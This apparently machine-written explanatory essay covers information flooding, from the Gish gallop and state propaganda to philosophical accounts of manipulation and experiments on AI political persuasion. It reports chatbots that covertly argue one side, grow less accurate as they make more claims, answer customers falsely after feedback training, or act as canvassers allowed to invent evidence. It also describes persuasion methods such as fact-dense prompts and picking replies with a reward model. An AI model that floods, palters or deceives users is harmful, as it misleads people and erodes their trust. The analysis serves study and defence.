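# How AI systems can manipulate people with large volumes of misleading or low-quality information, and how this can be detected

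## What flooding with information means, and how it worked before generative AI

Flooding is the practice of supplying more information than an audience can check or sort. It can mislead people even when every item is true, because enough irrelevant material will hide the item that matters. *Fear, Friction, and Flooding* (Roberts, 2014), a doctoral thesis in political science, used the word for one method of controlling information online. Debaters, propagandists and governments practised flooding long before computers could write. Generative AI, software that produces text, images or sound on request, now lets anyone with a chatbot do it, and a chatbot can also flood its own user.

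The effect of flooding depends on where the information goes. In a conversation, a chatbot can give one person many factual claims when they have time to check only one or two. In a shared channel, such as a social media feed, an email inbox or a comment section, the material competes for space with everything else that people need to read. The newest target is the sources AI systems draw on for their answers. Someone publishes pages in bulk so that an AI system will learn from them or retrieve them, and people may then get the claims from the system without ever seeing the pages. *Human-Centred Risk Mitigation for AI-Mediated Information Manipulation* (2026), a framework for investigating online campaigns, describes this risk as contamination that changes what later looks like a plausible synthesis. Whether flooding also counts as manipulation depends on how one defines manipulation.

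### The Gish gallop

The best-known example of flooding a single opponent with information comes from public debate. In *Debates and the Globetrotters*, Scott (1994) named this tactic the "Gish gallop" after Duane Gish, a creationist who often debated scientists about evolution. At the time, Scott, an anthropologist, ran the National Center for Science Education (NCSE), which defends the teaching of evolution.

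The technique depends on the format of a formal debate, which gives the creationist 45 minutes or an hour without interruption. The speaker fills that time with one-sentence assertions from many sciences, such as that there are no transitional fossils or that radiometric dating does not work. Scott gives the example of a debater who cites the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould as saying that the fossil record does not support gradual evolution. The opponent must then explain that Gould meant the pace of evolution, not whether it happened, and that a scientist's fame does not settle a question. This takes far longer than the original sentence, and the audience may know little biology. Even if the opponent rebuts a handful of the assertions, listeners still think "yeah, but" about the one that went unanswered.

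The galloper wants the audience to believe the claims, or at least to doubt the other side's case. It is hard to know how often this works, because Scott wrote from long experience and did not measure the tactic's effect. The essay also offers another explanation for the creationists' success, which is that their supporters filled the hall, sometimes arriving by the busload. Scott's remedy was to limit the debate to one agreed topic, with ten minutes to present, a five-minute rebuttal and a two-minute reply. Radio also helped, because Scott could interrupt and question claims as they were made.

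The claims used in this method need not be false. Scott's 2023 definition, quoted by NCSE, covers information, "accurate or not", that an opponent cannot refute in the time available. According to *Gish gallop* (2024), an entry on a word-history website, debaters have a separate name, squid ink, for a torrent of claims that are all accurate and relevant.

### The firehose of falsehood

States flood shared channels on a much larger scale. *The Russian "Firehose of Falsehood" Propaganda Model* (Paul and Matthews, 2016), a report for the American research organisation RAND, described how Russian propaganda had changed since the 2008 incursion into Georgia. It identified four features: high volume across many channels, speed and constant repetition, no commitment to truth, and no commitment to consistency.

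Producing this volume took money and staff. Paul and Matthews list RT, a broadcaster with a budget above $300 million a year; dozens of proxy news sites that hid or played down their Russian ties; and paid commenters known as trolls. One former troll described 12-hour shifts with a daily quota of 135 comments of at least 200 characters each, or about one comment every five minutes.

Propagandists who do not check facts can work faster and publish the first account of an event, and people tend to favor the first account they hear. Repetition then makes it familiar. If a story fails, they drop it and try another, as Russian sources did with their many explanations for the downing of Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 over Ukraine. Much of what propagandists published was true, which made the false parts easier to believe.

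Some of this material is meant to make people believe a claim, but much of it is meant to confuse them. Contradictions do little harm to the second aim, because an audience that has heard six accounts of a crash may conclude that nobody knows what happened. At a talk covered in RAND's *Beyond the Headlines* (2016), Paul said that "a falling tide sinks all boats", meaning that once most sources deserve distrust, people discount the few good ones too. The method is better documented than its success. Paul and Matthews draw on laboratory psychology to explain why the firehose might work, but they did not measure what its audiences came to believe, and they write only that Russia "seems to have enjoyed some success".

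### Flooding as censorship

The Chinese government flooded social media for a different purpose, to distract people. Journalists, scholars and internet users had long believed that it hired people to argue with its critics online, and nicknamed them the 50c party after a rumoured fee of half a yuan per comment. King, Pan and Roberts (2017), in *How the Chinese Government Fabricates Social Media Posts for Strategic Distraction*, checked this using emails that a blogger had released from the propaganda office in Zhanggong, a district of about 470,000 people. Government employees had emailed copies of their posts to the office to claim credit for the work.

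The researchers recovered 43,757 posts from these emails. They hand-coded a random sample of 200 and found none that argued with a critic or taunted a foreign country. Using a statistical method, they estimated that about 80% of the posts in the whole archive were what they called cheerleading, which included patriotic slogans, thanks to revolutionary martyrs, and encouragement to work harder. They also looked for signs of automation and concluded that people, not bots, had written the posts.

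King and colleagues infer that the posts were meant to distract people, above all from events that might bring crowds into the street. They reason that changing the subject lets an argument die, whereas arguing back tends to provoke more argument. The timing also suggests this purpose, since the posts came in bursts, several of them just after unrest or around dates when officials feared it. On the day of riots in Shanshan, in the Xinjiang region, the district sent an email at 5:30 p.m. that flagged three popular posts about Xinjiang. By 8:00 it was reporting hundreds of new posts of its own, on topics such as local economic development and President Xi Jinping's "China Dream".

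King and colleagues estimate that officials across China wrote 448 million such posts in 2013. A little over half went to government websites. The other 212 million were among some 80 billion posts on commercial platforms, or about one in 380. The paper's ratio of one in 178 is higher because it counts all 448 million. The total is also less certain than it appears, because it is scaled up from one district and the calculation uses two figures for Jiangxi province's internet users, about 20 million at one step and 14.68 million at the next. Using either figure throughout gives a national total nearer 328 million. On any of these estimates, the posts were a tiny share of the traffic, so any effect they had must have depended on concentrating them at chosen moments. The researchers could not measure how much the posts distracted people.

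Roberts's 2014 thesis already listed flooding alongside two other methods of censorship, fear, which deters people with punishment, and friction, which makes information slow or awkward to reach. In an interview with Farrell, in *China is weaponizing online distraction*, Roberts called flooding censorship through distraction and explained that it works, like friction, because internet users are impatient. Both make information harder to get without banning it. Roberts told Chen (2020), in *Molly Roberts on Censored*, that a small inconvenience is enough, since most people are busy and not very interested in politics. These methods tend to fail in a crisis, when people's own safety is at stake and they are willing to search harder.

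### Why a claim is cheaper to make than to check

The galloper, the troll and the official all benefit because a claim can be made in a sentence, while checking it takes a search, some background knowledge and time. In 2013 the Italian programmer Alberto Brandolini turned this into an internet adage that refuting nonsense takes an order of magnitude more energy than producing it. The figure is a quip, but if it were exact, a debater given the same time as an opponent would leave nine claims in ten unanswered, however good the debater was. Scott's format can help, even though it gives the rebuttal half as long as the opening, because it limits the number of claims.

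The Chinese posts give readers more to sort through. A reader looking for news of a riot has to get past tributes to martyrs, even though nobody needs to refute them.

People who face more information than they can check rely on shortcuts, and Paul and Matthews collect the experimental findings on these. When people care little about a subject, the number of arguments can sway them more than the quality. They rate a statement as truer if they have seen it before, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. They tend to favor experts when information is scarce and other users' views when it is plentiful. They also judge by appearance, so a site laid out like a news site gains some of the credibility of one. And they often remember a claim after forgetting where it came from, so a source they distrusted at the time can influence them later. The people Roberts describes simply stop looking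 for information.

These findings suggest that volume helps a persuader, other things being equal, and helps most with people who have little reason to care. The RAND review, which Paul and Matthews describe as "concise, but not exhaustive", does not establish how large the advantage is. Some of its evidence concerns the number of sources rather than the number of claims. Several people who reach the same conclusion by different arguments are more persuasive than one person who offers all the arguments. This evidence is more relevant to a feed full of fake accounts than to one chatbot that talks at length, because the chatbot's user knows that everything comes from the same place.

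### What generative AI changes

A language model is a neural network, a very large set of adjustable numerical connections, that has learned from text how to produce more text. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers make one. In pre-training, they run a very large number of examples through the network, which gives it a broad base of information. In post-training, they shape its behaviour by training it further on selected examples, or by rewarding some outputs and penalising others, often according to which answers people prefer. In principle, they can reward any quality they can score, including persuasiveness. A chatbot such as ChatGPT combines one or more models with a chat window and other components, such as web access, which lets it use pages published the same day in its answers.

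The most obvious change is that writing costs less. *InfoOps Bench* (2026), which tests how far AI models can help spread the claims of state-backed influence operations, notes that slow, expensive manual writing used to limit such operations. Models now write posts that are ready to publish, in dozens of languages, at little cost. A current model can produce the Russian troll's daily quota of 27,000 characters in a few minutes.

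Generative AI also makes it easy to reword a message many times while keeping its meaning. A campaign that pastes the same sentence into a thousand accounts is easy to spot, and readers may notice it too. *Human-Centred Risk Mitigation for AI-Mediated Information Manipulation* describes the aim of varying the wording as making an opinion look spontaneous and widespread. *The Generative AI Paradox* (2026) adds that operators can produce thousands of variants and test which ones draw the best response. Defenders who once looked for a small number of fakes then have to manage a stream of plausible variations. If people do give extra weight to a conclusion that seems to come from many independent sources, the ability to vary text easily may matter more than the ability to produce a lot of it.

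Earlier floods of information were also mostly one-way. Trolls did argue with other users, but every reply took a person's time. A chatbot can answer each objection immediately, for as long as the user continues. This weakens the defence that worked for Scott on the radio, because a user who interrupts to question one claim gets a fluent reply that may contain several more claims to check.

None of this guarantees an audience. The platform safety staff in *How Generative AI Empowers Attackers and Defenders* (2026) feared that AI would lead to "flooding the zone" with easily produced material. Yet the first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) cites experts who argue that the main bottleneck for large-scale fake content is distributing it, not generating it. This objection is strongest for shared channels, where a post needs followers or a recommendation algorithm to reach people. It is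 weaker for chatbot conversations, since the user has already come to the chatbot. A planted page only needs to get into the training data or search results of an AI system that already has millions of users.

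## When an excess of information counts as manipulation

An encyclopedia holds more than any reader can check, and nobody calls it manipulative. To call a flood of information manipulation is to make a further charge about how it works on people, or about what the person behind it wanted. Philosophers disagree about what that charge amounts to, and four cases bring out the disagreement:

- An operator instructs a chatbot to win support for a road toll. The chatbot gives the user 25 claims in favour, all true, and none against.
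- A model writes long-winded answers because its training rewarded length.
- A political campaign runs a bot that argues for its candidate and invents some of its facts.
- A content farm, a business that publishes cheap articles in bulk, wants only advertising revenue and does not mind what its readers believe.

### The main accounts of manipulation

Most philosophers contrast manipulation with both rational persuasion, which offers people reasons they can weigh, and coercion, which leaves them no acceptable alternative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), in its 2026 revision, sorts most theories into those that define manipulation as bypassing reason, as trickery, or as pressure.

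The usual example of bypassing reason is subliminal advertising, which is popularly imagined to change what people buy without any deliberation. If manipulation requires this, a flood of claims manipulates nobody, because readers do think about what they read. A looser version counts any non-rational influence on a decision, but this includes too much, such as dressing up for a job interview. Under this version, a list of 25 claims would count as manipulation if it persuaded by its length, whatever it contained, much as the interview suit does, but not if it persuaded because each claim gave the reader a reason. A third version, by the philosopher Massimo Renzo, fits flooding better. It holds that manipulators exploit people's ability to act on reasons so that they respond to those reasons badly. An example would be a conscientious reader who works through all 25 claims and so never looks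 for the other side's case.

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, emphasize concealment. In their view, manipulators influence someone's decisions intentionally and covertly, by exploiting weaknesses in how that person decides. Influence is covert if the target is unaware of it and could not easily become aware of it. Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) take up this idea in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, defining AI manipulation as covertly steering a user towards a hidden objective.

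Flooding does not easily fit a definition of manipulation as hidden influence, because users can see the text. To meet that definition, something other than the text must be hidden. This could be the chatbot's aim, if users mistake an advocate for a neutral adviser. It could also be the claims that the chatbot left out, or the fact that users are being swayed by the number of arguments. A notice could reveal the aim, but it would not supply the missing claims.

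Critics of the hidden-influence account point to tactics that are both manipulative and obvious, such as guilt trips and nagging. Nagging is a kind of flooding by repetition, and a teenager who nags for a phone hides nothing. Susser and colleagues suspect that people who seem to use such tactics openly have usually tried to hide them and failed. That is plausible for guilt trips but not for nagging, which wears people down whether or not they notice it. Theories of manipulation as pressure can more easily explain why nagging is manipulative, and they would also cover a user who agrees with a chatbot just to end the conversation. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (Franklin, Tomei and Gorman, 2023) treats covertness as a good but imperfect proxy for manipulation.

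The best-known trickery theory, from Noggle's *Manipulative Actions* (1996), holds that beliefs, desires and emotions each have standards, and that a manipulator tries to make them fall short. A belief falls short if it is false, and attention falls short if someone dwells on a thing that matters less to the choice at hand. A flood of irrelevant truths can therefore manipulate people without giving them a single false belief. Werner (2024), in *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation*, classes this theory as influencer-centred because it depends on what the influencer is trying to do. On this theory, campaigners who send 25 claims that they sincerely think are the important ones do not manipulate anyone, however lopsided the reader's view becomes. Other trickery theorists ask whether the resulting belief or emotion really is faulty, and they could conclude that the campaigners do manipulate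 the reader. In 2025 Noggle widened the theory to cover choices that people make against their own better judgement, so it now also covers wearing people down.

Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, set out four criteria with software in mind:

- **Incentive:** influencing people would have increased the system's reward during training.
- **Intent:** one can understand the system as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective.
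- **Covertness:** the person is unaware of how the system is trying to change their behaviour, beliefs or preferences.
- **Harm:** the influence leaves the person worse off than they would otherwise have been.

A system's incentives, its intent, people's awareness of its influence and the harm it causes are hard to combine into one definition of manipulation. A system may have an incentive to manipulate people but never act on it, and researchers do not agree on how to measure intent. Asking people whether a system influenced them may prompt them to say yes. Whether a change in someone's politics is harmful is itself a political question.

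Carroll and colleagues think covertness is probably necessary for manipulation. People who know about the influence are being persuaded if they assent to it and coerced if they do not. Visible flooding falls between the two. Someone who recognises a Gish gallop and still cannot dismiss the one unanswered claim has not assented to the influence, but they have not been coerced either, because they can close the window at any time.

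*Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI* (Tarsney, 2024) requires neither intent nor concealment and considers only a statement's effect. An AI system's statement is deceptive if it leads people away from the beliefs they would endorse under "semi-ideal" conditions, in which they have all the relevant information and enough time to think. It is manipulative if it leads them away from the choices they would endorse under those conditions. This account fits flooding best, because flooding uses up people's time and makes relevant information hard to find. It also explains why the encyclopedia is harmless, since its readers can take as long as they want.

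Tarsney defines deception for single statements, but the claims in a flood work together, so the definition needs to be applied to the conversation as a whole. One true claim in favour of a toll may barely change anyone's mind, while 25 with no opposing claims might. Tarsney deliberately chose conditions that researchers could approximate. They could give one group the 25 claims, give another group both sides and a free afternoon to consider them, and compare what the two groups believe.

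### Persuasion, deception, error and indifference to truth

Jones and Bergen (2024), in *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*, describe rational persuasion as open argument that other people can question. They acknowledge that there may be no clear line between this and manipulation, and give the selective use of facts as an example. A large volume of claims makes the line even less clear, because each claim may be open to question while the full set takes too long to check. If checking one claim takes two minutes, checking 25 takes 50, and few people will spend that long on a chat about a toll.

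Susser and colleagues and Jones and Bergen both treat deception as the kind of manipulation that works through false beliefs. Deception does not require false statements. Carroll and colleagues give the example of someone who wants to keep a friend off a plane and tells them about recent crashes that really happened. Flooding people with information can manipulate them without deceiving them, because if the firehose of falsehood only confuses them, they may hold no false belief.

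Researchers disagree about whether deception always bypasses a person's reasoning. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (2024) holds that it does. Susser and colleagues describe a case in which it does not. Someone gets their partner to clean the house by falsely saying that the partner's mother is coming to visit, and the partner reasons well from a false premise. If Susser and colleagues are right, a large volume of invented facts can mislead even careful thinkers, and telling people to think harder will not protect them.

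Error is also distinct from manipulation. Language models sometimes hallucinate, meaning they make false statements with no pattern that serves a purpose. Jones and Bergen distinguish this from what they call strategic deception by asking whether the falsehoods depend on instructions or rewards. A strategically deceptive system answers truthfully or falsely depending on which its instructions or rewards favor.

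Liars keep track of the truth in order to avoid it, but speakers may also be indifferent to whether what they say is true, which the philosopher Harry Frankfurt (1986) called bullshit. *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) measures this indifference in AI models. It uses a model's answers to multiple-choice questions to estimate the probability the model assigns to each statement, then records whether the model asserts that the statement is true. The index is 1 − |*r*|, where *r* is the correlation between these probabilities and the model's assertions. An honest model has an *r* near 1 and a consistent liar has one near −1, so both score close to 0. A model whose assertions are unrelated to its probability estimates scores close to 1. A model that makes honest mistakes also scores low, because it asserts statements it rates as probable.

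The researchers tested this in a simulated shop, where an assistant answered questions about products. They compared models before and after training on human feedback, which rewarded answers that satisfied users. When Llama-3-8b, one of these models, had no information about whether a product had the feature a customer wanted, it answered yes 20.9% of the time before this training and 84.5% afterwards. When its information showed that the feature was missing, the share of yes answers rose from 11.8% to 67.9%. The index rose by 0.285. Liang and colleagues conclude that the model had stopped reporting the facts more than it had become confused about them. These results are evidence of what a reward for immediate satisfaction can do, but they don't establish how current chatbots behave, because Llama-3-8b is a small model from 2024 and was trained with that specific reward.

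Liang and colleagues also count paltering, which means misleading people with true statements, as a form of bullshit. This fits poorly with their index, because an advocate who palters has to keep track of what is true, and one who asserts only true things would score close to 0. The chatbot with 25 true claims is therefore not indifferent to truth in Frankfurt's sense, even though it may badly mislead people.

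### How the accounts judge the four cases

Whether the toll chatbot manipulates depends first on what the user knows. If the user knows it is arguing for one side, its aim is no more hidden than a defence lawyer's. Tarsney points out that people tolerate a lot of one-sidedness from each other. For example, a car maker may advertise a safety award and leave out that a competitor won one from a more credible body. People expect this, and because they are roughly equal in ability, nobody can gain too much from it. Both reasons are weaker for a system that can produce 25 claims on any subject for millions of users at once.

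Under the hidden-influence account, the chatbot is manipulative if the user does not know what it is doing. Under Tarsney's definition, the tactic is deceptive only if the toll is a bad idea by the users' own standards. If they would still support the toll after hearing the other side, the chatbot has only led them to a position they would have reached anyway. Anyone who thinks the tactic is wrong in both cases needs an account based on the method of influence, such as Susser and colleagues' or Noggle's.

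Under theories that require intent, the long-winded model is not manipulative, since nobody meant to influence its users. Carroll and colleagues note that training on human approval gives a system an incentive to win that approval by any means available, possibly including manipulation. But the approval this model won came from raters, not from the later users who only put up with its long-windedness.

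*Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (Klenk, 2024) argues that responsible development of generative AI requires a suitable concept of manipulation. Klenk's own concept, proposed in 2022, allows a stricter verdict. It holds that manipulators are careless, in that they influence people without regard to whether their method reveals any reasons. A developer who rewards length without considering its effect on readers might therefore count as a manipulator. The shop experiment gives some grounds for leniency. Liang and colleagues found that fluent padding had no significant effect on how well buyers' choices served them, while paltering made those choices worse, and this harm nearly doubled after the training. Long-windedness therefore seems to be a defect rather than manipulation, unless it buries something the reader needed.

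The campaign bot is the least disputed case. If the campaign told it to invent facts, this is ordinary deception. If the campaign told it only to persuade, staff might unknowingly send out falsehoods, as Tarsney warns. The philosopher Marcia Baron would still call that manipulation, because in her view it is enough to aim to influence people and be reckless about how one does it. One could also apply Jones and Bergen's test by asking the same model the same questions without the instruction to persuade. If it invents fewer facts, the ones it invented for the campaign are not just errors.

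Because this bot makes many claims, a reader can check some of them properly and still miss the false ones, an advantage that a bot with a single lie doesn't have. If 5 of its 25 claims are false, a reader who properly checks two at random has a 63% chance of finding that both are true, and may then trust the rest.

The content farm comes closest to pure indifference to truth. It does not try to change anyone's opinions, so under most accounts it would not count as manipulating its readers' beliefs. But it does seek clicks, and a headline that oversells the article covertly influences the decision to click. By Noggle's standard for attention, a farm that knows its articles are not worth reading manipulates people into reading them. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) makes a similar point about platforms that keep people scrolling. Spending one evening scrolling instead of doing the laundry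 is a trivial loss, but such losses can add up to years.

The farm may also do harm that is not manipulation. If its articles fill a page of search results, someone may miss a product recall that nobody was trying to hide. The Chinese officials who posted patriotic slogans after a riot could crowd out news in the same way, but on purpose. Philosophers disagree about whether even this is manipulation, because the officials changed what people would find without directly altering how anyone reasoned about it. Some writers call this situational manipulation, while others, such as Claudia Mills, reserve the word "manipulation" for interference with a person's thinking.

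### Whether a system without intentions can manipulate

On the traditional view, deceiving people requires intending to give them a belief that one thinks is false. Many accounts of manipulation also require some kind of intention. It is controversial whether language models have beliefs or intentions, so one option is to say that only the people who build and use them can manipulate anyone. This keeps responsibility with people who can answer for it. *Manipulation and the AI Act* suggests several places to look for the intention, including the designers, the product, the user, and the effects that someone should have foreseen.

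Defining manipulation by intention is difficult because sometimes no person has the relevant intention. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an algorithm that tries out different notifications and layouts and keeps those that make people buy more. It could arrive at a design that anyone would call manipulative if a human had chosen it, even though its makers never thought of that design. It is also doubtful that manipulation by humans requires intention. The philosopher Kate Manne describes a woman, Joan, who gives extravagant gifts to relatives who neglect her. The gifts seem designed to make them feel guilty, although Joan does not consciously intend this. Small children also manipulate their parents before they can form complicated plans.

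Tarsney therefore argues that a system should be judged by its effects. One that can talk voters into supporting an authoritarian is dangerous "regardless of what's going on inside its head". Jones and Bergen object that dropping intention loses a useful distinction. A chatbot that makes random mistakes and one that misleads people whenever doing so is advantageous may both leave users with false beliefs, but the second is likely to be more dangerous when used by someone with bad motives. Carroll and colleagues add that a definition without intent would cover a system that accidentally did something covert and harmful once while trying out behaviours in training.

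Carroll and colleagues define intent by behaviour. If a system changes its methods whenever circumstances change, always in a way that preserves its influence over someone, that influence looks planned. This definition does not depend on whether the system has a mind, and they insist that it does not excuse the designers. Liang and colleagues go further and attribute an "effective intent" to models, based on the outcomes they prioritise. Some philosophers prefer a compromise, in which technology manipulates only in a looser sense or exerts "manipulation-like" influence.

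Much of this dispute is about blame. Researchers can find out whether volume misleads people by measuring its effect on their beliefs, as Tarsney proposes, without establishing intent. Intent matters more for deciding who is responsible, and for predicting whether a system will keep misleading people once its instructions or rewards change. The harm is also disputed. Susser and colleagues hold that manipulation threatens people's autonomy, their ability to make their own decisions. *Autonomy and online manipulation* argues in response that a manipulated person can still be fully autonomous, and that only empirical research can show whether manipulative technology reduces autonomy.

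### The argument that volume lets AI mislead people at scale

Tarsney worries that even if everyone held AI-written content to ordinary standards of honesty, advertisers and political parties might still change collective behaviour through "the sheer scale of their persuasive efforts". Applied to conversations with chatbots, the argument has four premises:

1. AI can make far more claims than people can.
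2. More claims persuade more.
3. Listeners cannot screen out the false ones.
4. People meet this kind of persuasion in ordinary life.

If all four premises are true, AI can mislead people at scale through volume alone. The first premise concerns both throughput, the rate at which a persuader produces text, and claim density, the number of checkable claims it makes in one conversation. High throughput doesn't always mean high claim density, because a model can write at great length and assert very little.

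The second premise is true only if adding claims, with everything else the same, makes a conversation more persuasive. A correlation between the number of claims and persuasiveness wouldn't be enough to show this, because better models or more interested users might cause both.

Without the third premise, a large volume of information might leave people better informed, because a listener who reliably discounted false claims would learn something from the true ones if most were true. The premise does not cover the toll chatbot, however, because the chatbot made no false claims. To show that such a chatbot misleads people, one would have to show that they fail to notice, or to allow for, what it left out.

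The fourth premise matters because people in an experiment have agreed to sit through a conversation they might otherwise never start, or might leave after one reply. Jones and Bergen also mention that AI persuasion on opposite sides of an issue may cancel out. Tarsney doubts that anyone can count on this, since one party could gain an advantage in an election just by getting a better model first.

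## What happens when a chatbot fills a conversation with factual claims

The main evidence that chatbots are more persuasive when they make more factual claims comes from three experiments in the UK, reported in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (*Science*, December 2025). Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues tested 19 language models on 707 political positions. The best predictor of a model's persuasiveness was the number of checkable claims it made. The methods that made models more persuasive usually made them less accurate too.

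### How the experiments worked

Between December 2024 and May 2025, the researchers recruited UK adults through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. The reported sample size, 76,977, is the number of responses. These came from 42,357 people, many of whom took part more than once.

Each participant received one political position, for example that the UK should cut its carbon emissions to zero by 2050 even if food, fuel and housing cost more. On scales from 0 to 100, they rated how much they supported it, whether it was a bad idea and whether it would have good consequences. They explained their view in writing, talked to a chatbot that argued for the position, and then answered the same questions again. A control group had no persuasive conversation, and most of its members chatted with an AI about something harmless, such as dogs or iPhones. The persuasive effect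 is the difference between the two groups' average ratings at the end.

Participants had to stay for two turns to earn their fee and could stay for up to ten. They earned nothing extra for staying longer, but the average conversation lasted seven turns and nine minutes.

The consent form told participants they might talk to an AI, but the researchers instructed the models not to reveal that they were trying to persuade anyone. This matters for definitions of manipulation that depend on a hidden aim. Some participants probably guessed the aim because the chatbot argued for one side throughout, but the set-up still resembles covert influence more than a debate with a declared advocate would.

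Talking to a model persuaded people more than reading its arguments. A 200-word message from OpenAI's GPT-4o moved readers 6.1 points, and a conversation with the same model added 2.9. For GPT-4.5, a larger OpenAI model, the message moved readers 6.9 points and the conversation added 3.6. One month later, between 36% and 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained. A chatbot can make more claims in a conversation than in a short message, but it can also answer objections, so this comparison doesn't show how much each contributed.

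### Facts compared with stories, values and personal details

The researchers gave each model one of eight prompts at random. The basic prompt told it only to be as persuasive as it could. Others told it to tell stories, to show that other people agreed, to appeal to the user's moral values, to argue like a professional debater, or to listen at length before arguing, a method campaigners call deep canvassing. One prompt described all these strategies and let the model choose among them.

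The information prompt instructed the model to lead with its strongest evidence, concentrate on facts the user was unlikely to know, and cite specific studies and experts. It included no target number of claims and no instruction to use falsehoods. It was the most persuasive of the eight prompts, with an effect of 10.6 points, 27% more than the basic prompt's 8.3. The next-best prompt beat the basic one by only 1.4 points. Deep canvassing and moral appeals did worse than the basic prompt. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that these two strategies might still work well for human campaigners, because people may find an AI less empathetic.

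The researchers then counted the claims by using GPT-4o to extract them, and compared a sample of its results with those of professional fact-checkers. The version of GPT-4o that OpenAI released in March 2025 made more than 25 claims per conversation under the information prompt, and fewer than 10 under the other prompts. In a conversation of average length, 25 claims is nearly three a minute.

Across the eight prompts, persuasion rose by 0.30 points with each additional claim (95% interval 0.23 to 0.38). The correlation between claim density and persuasion was 0.77, but its strength is very uncertain because the interval runs from 0.09 to 0.99. Participants' ratings of how much they had learned showed the same pattern as the claim counts.

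Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that claim density explains 44% of the variation in persuasive effect across all conditions, and 75% among models that companies had post-trained for general use. These percentages describe differences between conditions, such as one prompt and another, and don't explain why some users are persuaded and others are not.

They also don't show whether the extra claims caused the persuasion. The information prompt included instructions to use analogies, explain things clearly and sound authoritative, any of which might have made the AI more persuasive. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) tested this more directly by slowing and shortening the AI's messages.

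Tailoring the argument to the person made little difference. The researchers gave models the participant's starting opinion and reasons, and also trained some on details such as age, education and party. On average, personalisation added 0.43 points to an effect of 8.5, and no method added more than one point. Someone using large numbers of claims to persuade people therefore needs to know very little about each person, and can use nearly the same instructions for everyone.

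Larger models were more persuasive, though by less than one might expect. A tenfold increase in pre-training computing power was associated with a gain of 1.6 points. The August 2024 and March 2025 versions of GPT-4o, which the researchers treat as equal in size, differed by 3.5 points. The difference must come from changes OpenAI made in post-training, which outsiders cannot see.

### Training a system to pick the most persuasive reply

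Reward modelling can make a chatbot more persuasive without telling it which strategy to use. A reward model is a second AI model that scores the chatbot's possible replies. To build one, Hackenburg and colleagues took 56,283 earlier conversations and cut each into partial conversations that stopped after the first turn, the second turn, and so on. They then trained a copy of GPT-4o to predict, from each partial conversation, how persuasive the whole conversation would be. They also trained it to predict other things, such as the user's next message and how much the user would enjoy the conversation, which helped stop it memorising its examples.

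The reward model then selected the chatbot's replies during live conversations, without changing the chatbot itself. Each time a participant sent a message, the chatbot wrote 12 candidate replies, or 20 in the third experiment. The reward model scored them all, and the participant saw only the one with the highest score.

Adding a reward model raised the persuasive effect of two open models from Meta's Llama family by 2.3 points, from 7.3 points. It made the small Llama-3.1-8B, which can run on a laptop, at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Persuaders therefore do not need access to a leading company's system, although the reward model here was built from GPT-4o. Fine-tuning the Llama models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations brought no reliable gain.

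For GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and other models from leading companies, reward modelling added only about 0.6 points to an effect of 9.8. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that these models write similar candidate responses, so selecting among them with a reward model makes little difference.

The researchers present reward modelling as further evidence that claim density matters, because it also increased the number of claims. But it added only 1.15 claims per conversation to the Llama models. At 0.30 points per claim, that accounts for about 0.35 of the 2.3 points the models gained. If the rate from the prompts applies here, most of the gain came from something else about the chosen replies. They may have made better claims, or responded more closely to what the user had said. This suggests that training can also make a chatbot more persuasive in ways other than increasing the number of claims.

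### The cost in accuracy

The researchers classed 81% of the chatbots' claims as accurate. They had a version of GPT-4o with web search score each claim from 0 to 100, and counted a claim as accurate if it scored above 50.

The share of accurate claims fell when models were given the information prompt. For the March 2025 GPT-4o, 62% of claims were accurate with this prompt, against 78% with the other prompts. GPT-4.5's share fell from 70% to 56% in the second experiment and from 82% to 72% in the third. Reward modelling lowered the Llama models' share by 2.2 percentage points. The newer GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the older one, but its share of accurate claims was 12.5 percentage points lower.

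Persuasion and accuracy can also improve together. Among the open models that the researchers fine-tuned in the same way, larger ones were both more persuasive and more accurate. The models that imitated successful conversations became 4.9 percentage points more accurate and no less persuasive. The trade-off between persuasion and accuracy therefore depends on how someone makes a model persuasive.

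To estimate what a determined persuader could achieve, the researchers looked for the most persuasive combination of model, prompt, personalisation and training. They used one part of the data to predict which conversations would persuade people most, and another part to measure the effect of the top 500. The last two rows of the table were calculated by multiplying the researchers' figures.

| | Average condition | Most persuasive set-up |
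|---|---|---|
| Persuasive effect | 9.4 points | 15.9 points |
| Persuasive effect on people who disagreed at first | 15.2 points | 26.1 points |
| Checkable claims per conversation | 5.6 | 22.5 |
| Share of claims inaccurate | 16% | 30% |
| Inaccurate claims per conversation | about 1 | about 7 |
| Accurate claims per conversation | about 5 | about 16 |

A person in the most persuasive set-up heard about seven inaccurate claims in a few minutes, compared with about one in an average conversation. A little under half of the increase came from the larger number of claims, since 22.5 claims would have included between three and four inaccurate ones even if the inaccurate share had stayed at 16%. The rest came from that share nearly doubling. The person also heard about three times as many accurate claims, so it is unclear whether they ended up better or worse informed.

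Hackenburg and colleagues also tested whether inaccurate claims made the models more persuasive. They told one model, Llama-3.1-405B, to act as an unscrupulous canvasser who could make up evidence whenever this would persuade better than the truth. Its persuasive effect was 0.7 points lower than that of the same model with the ordinary information prompt, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The researchers also compared all their conditions and found no sign that inaccurate claims added to a model's persuasiveness after accounting for the total number of claims.

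Both results suggest that falsehoods are a by-product of persuasion rather than its cause. But the experiment with the canvasser is weaker evidence than it looks, because the model barely followed its instructions. Its share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points, which is one extra inaccurate claim in every four conversations of ten claims each. That could hardly have changed anyone's mind. A model that did invent its best evidence might persuade better, or it might lose people's trust.

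### Whether models run out of reliable facts

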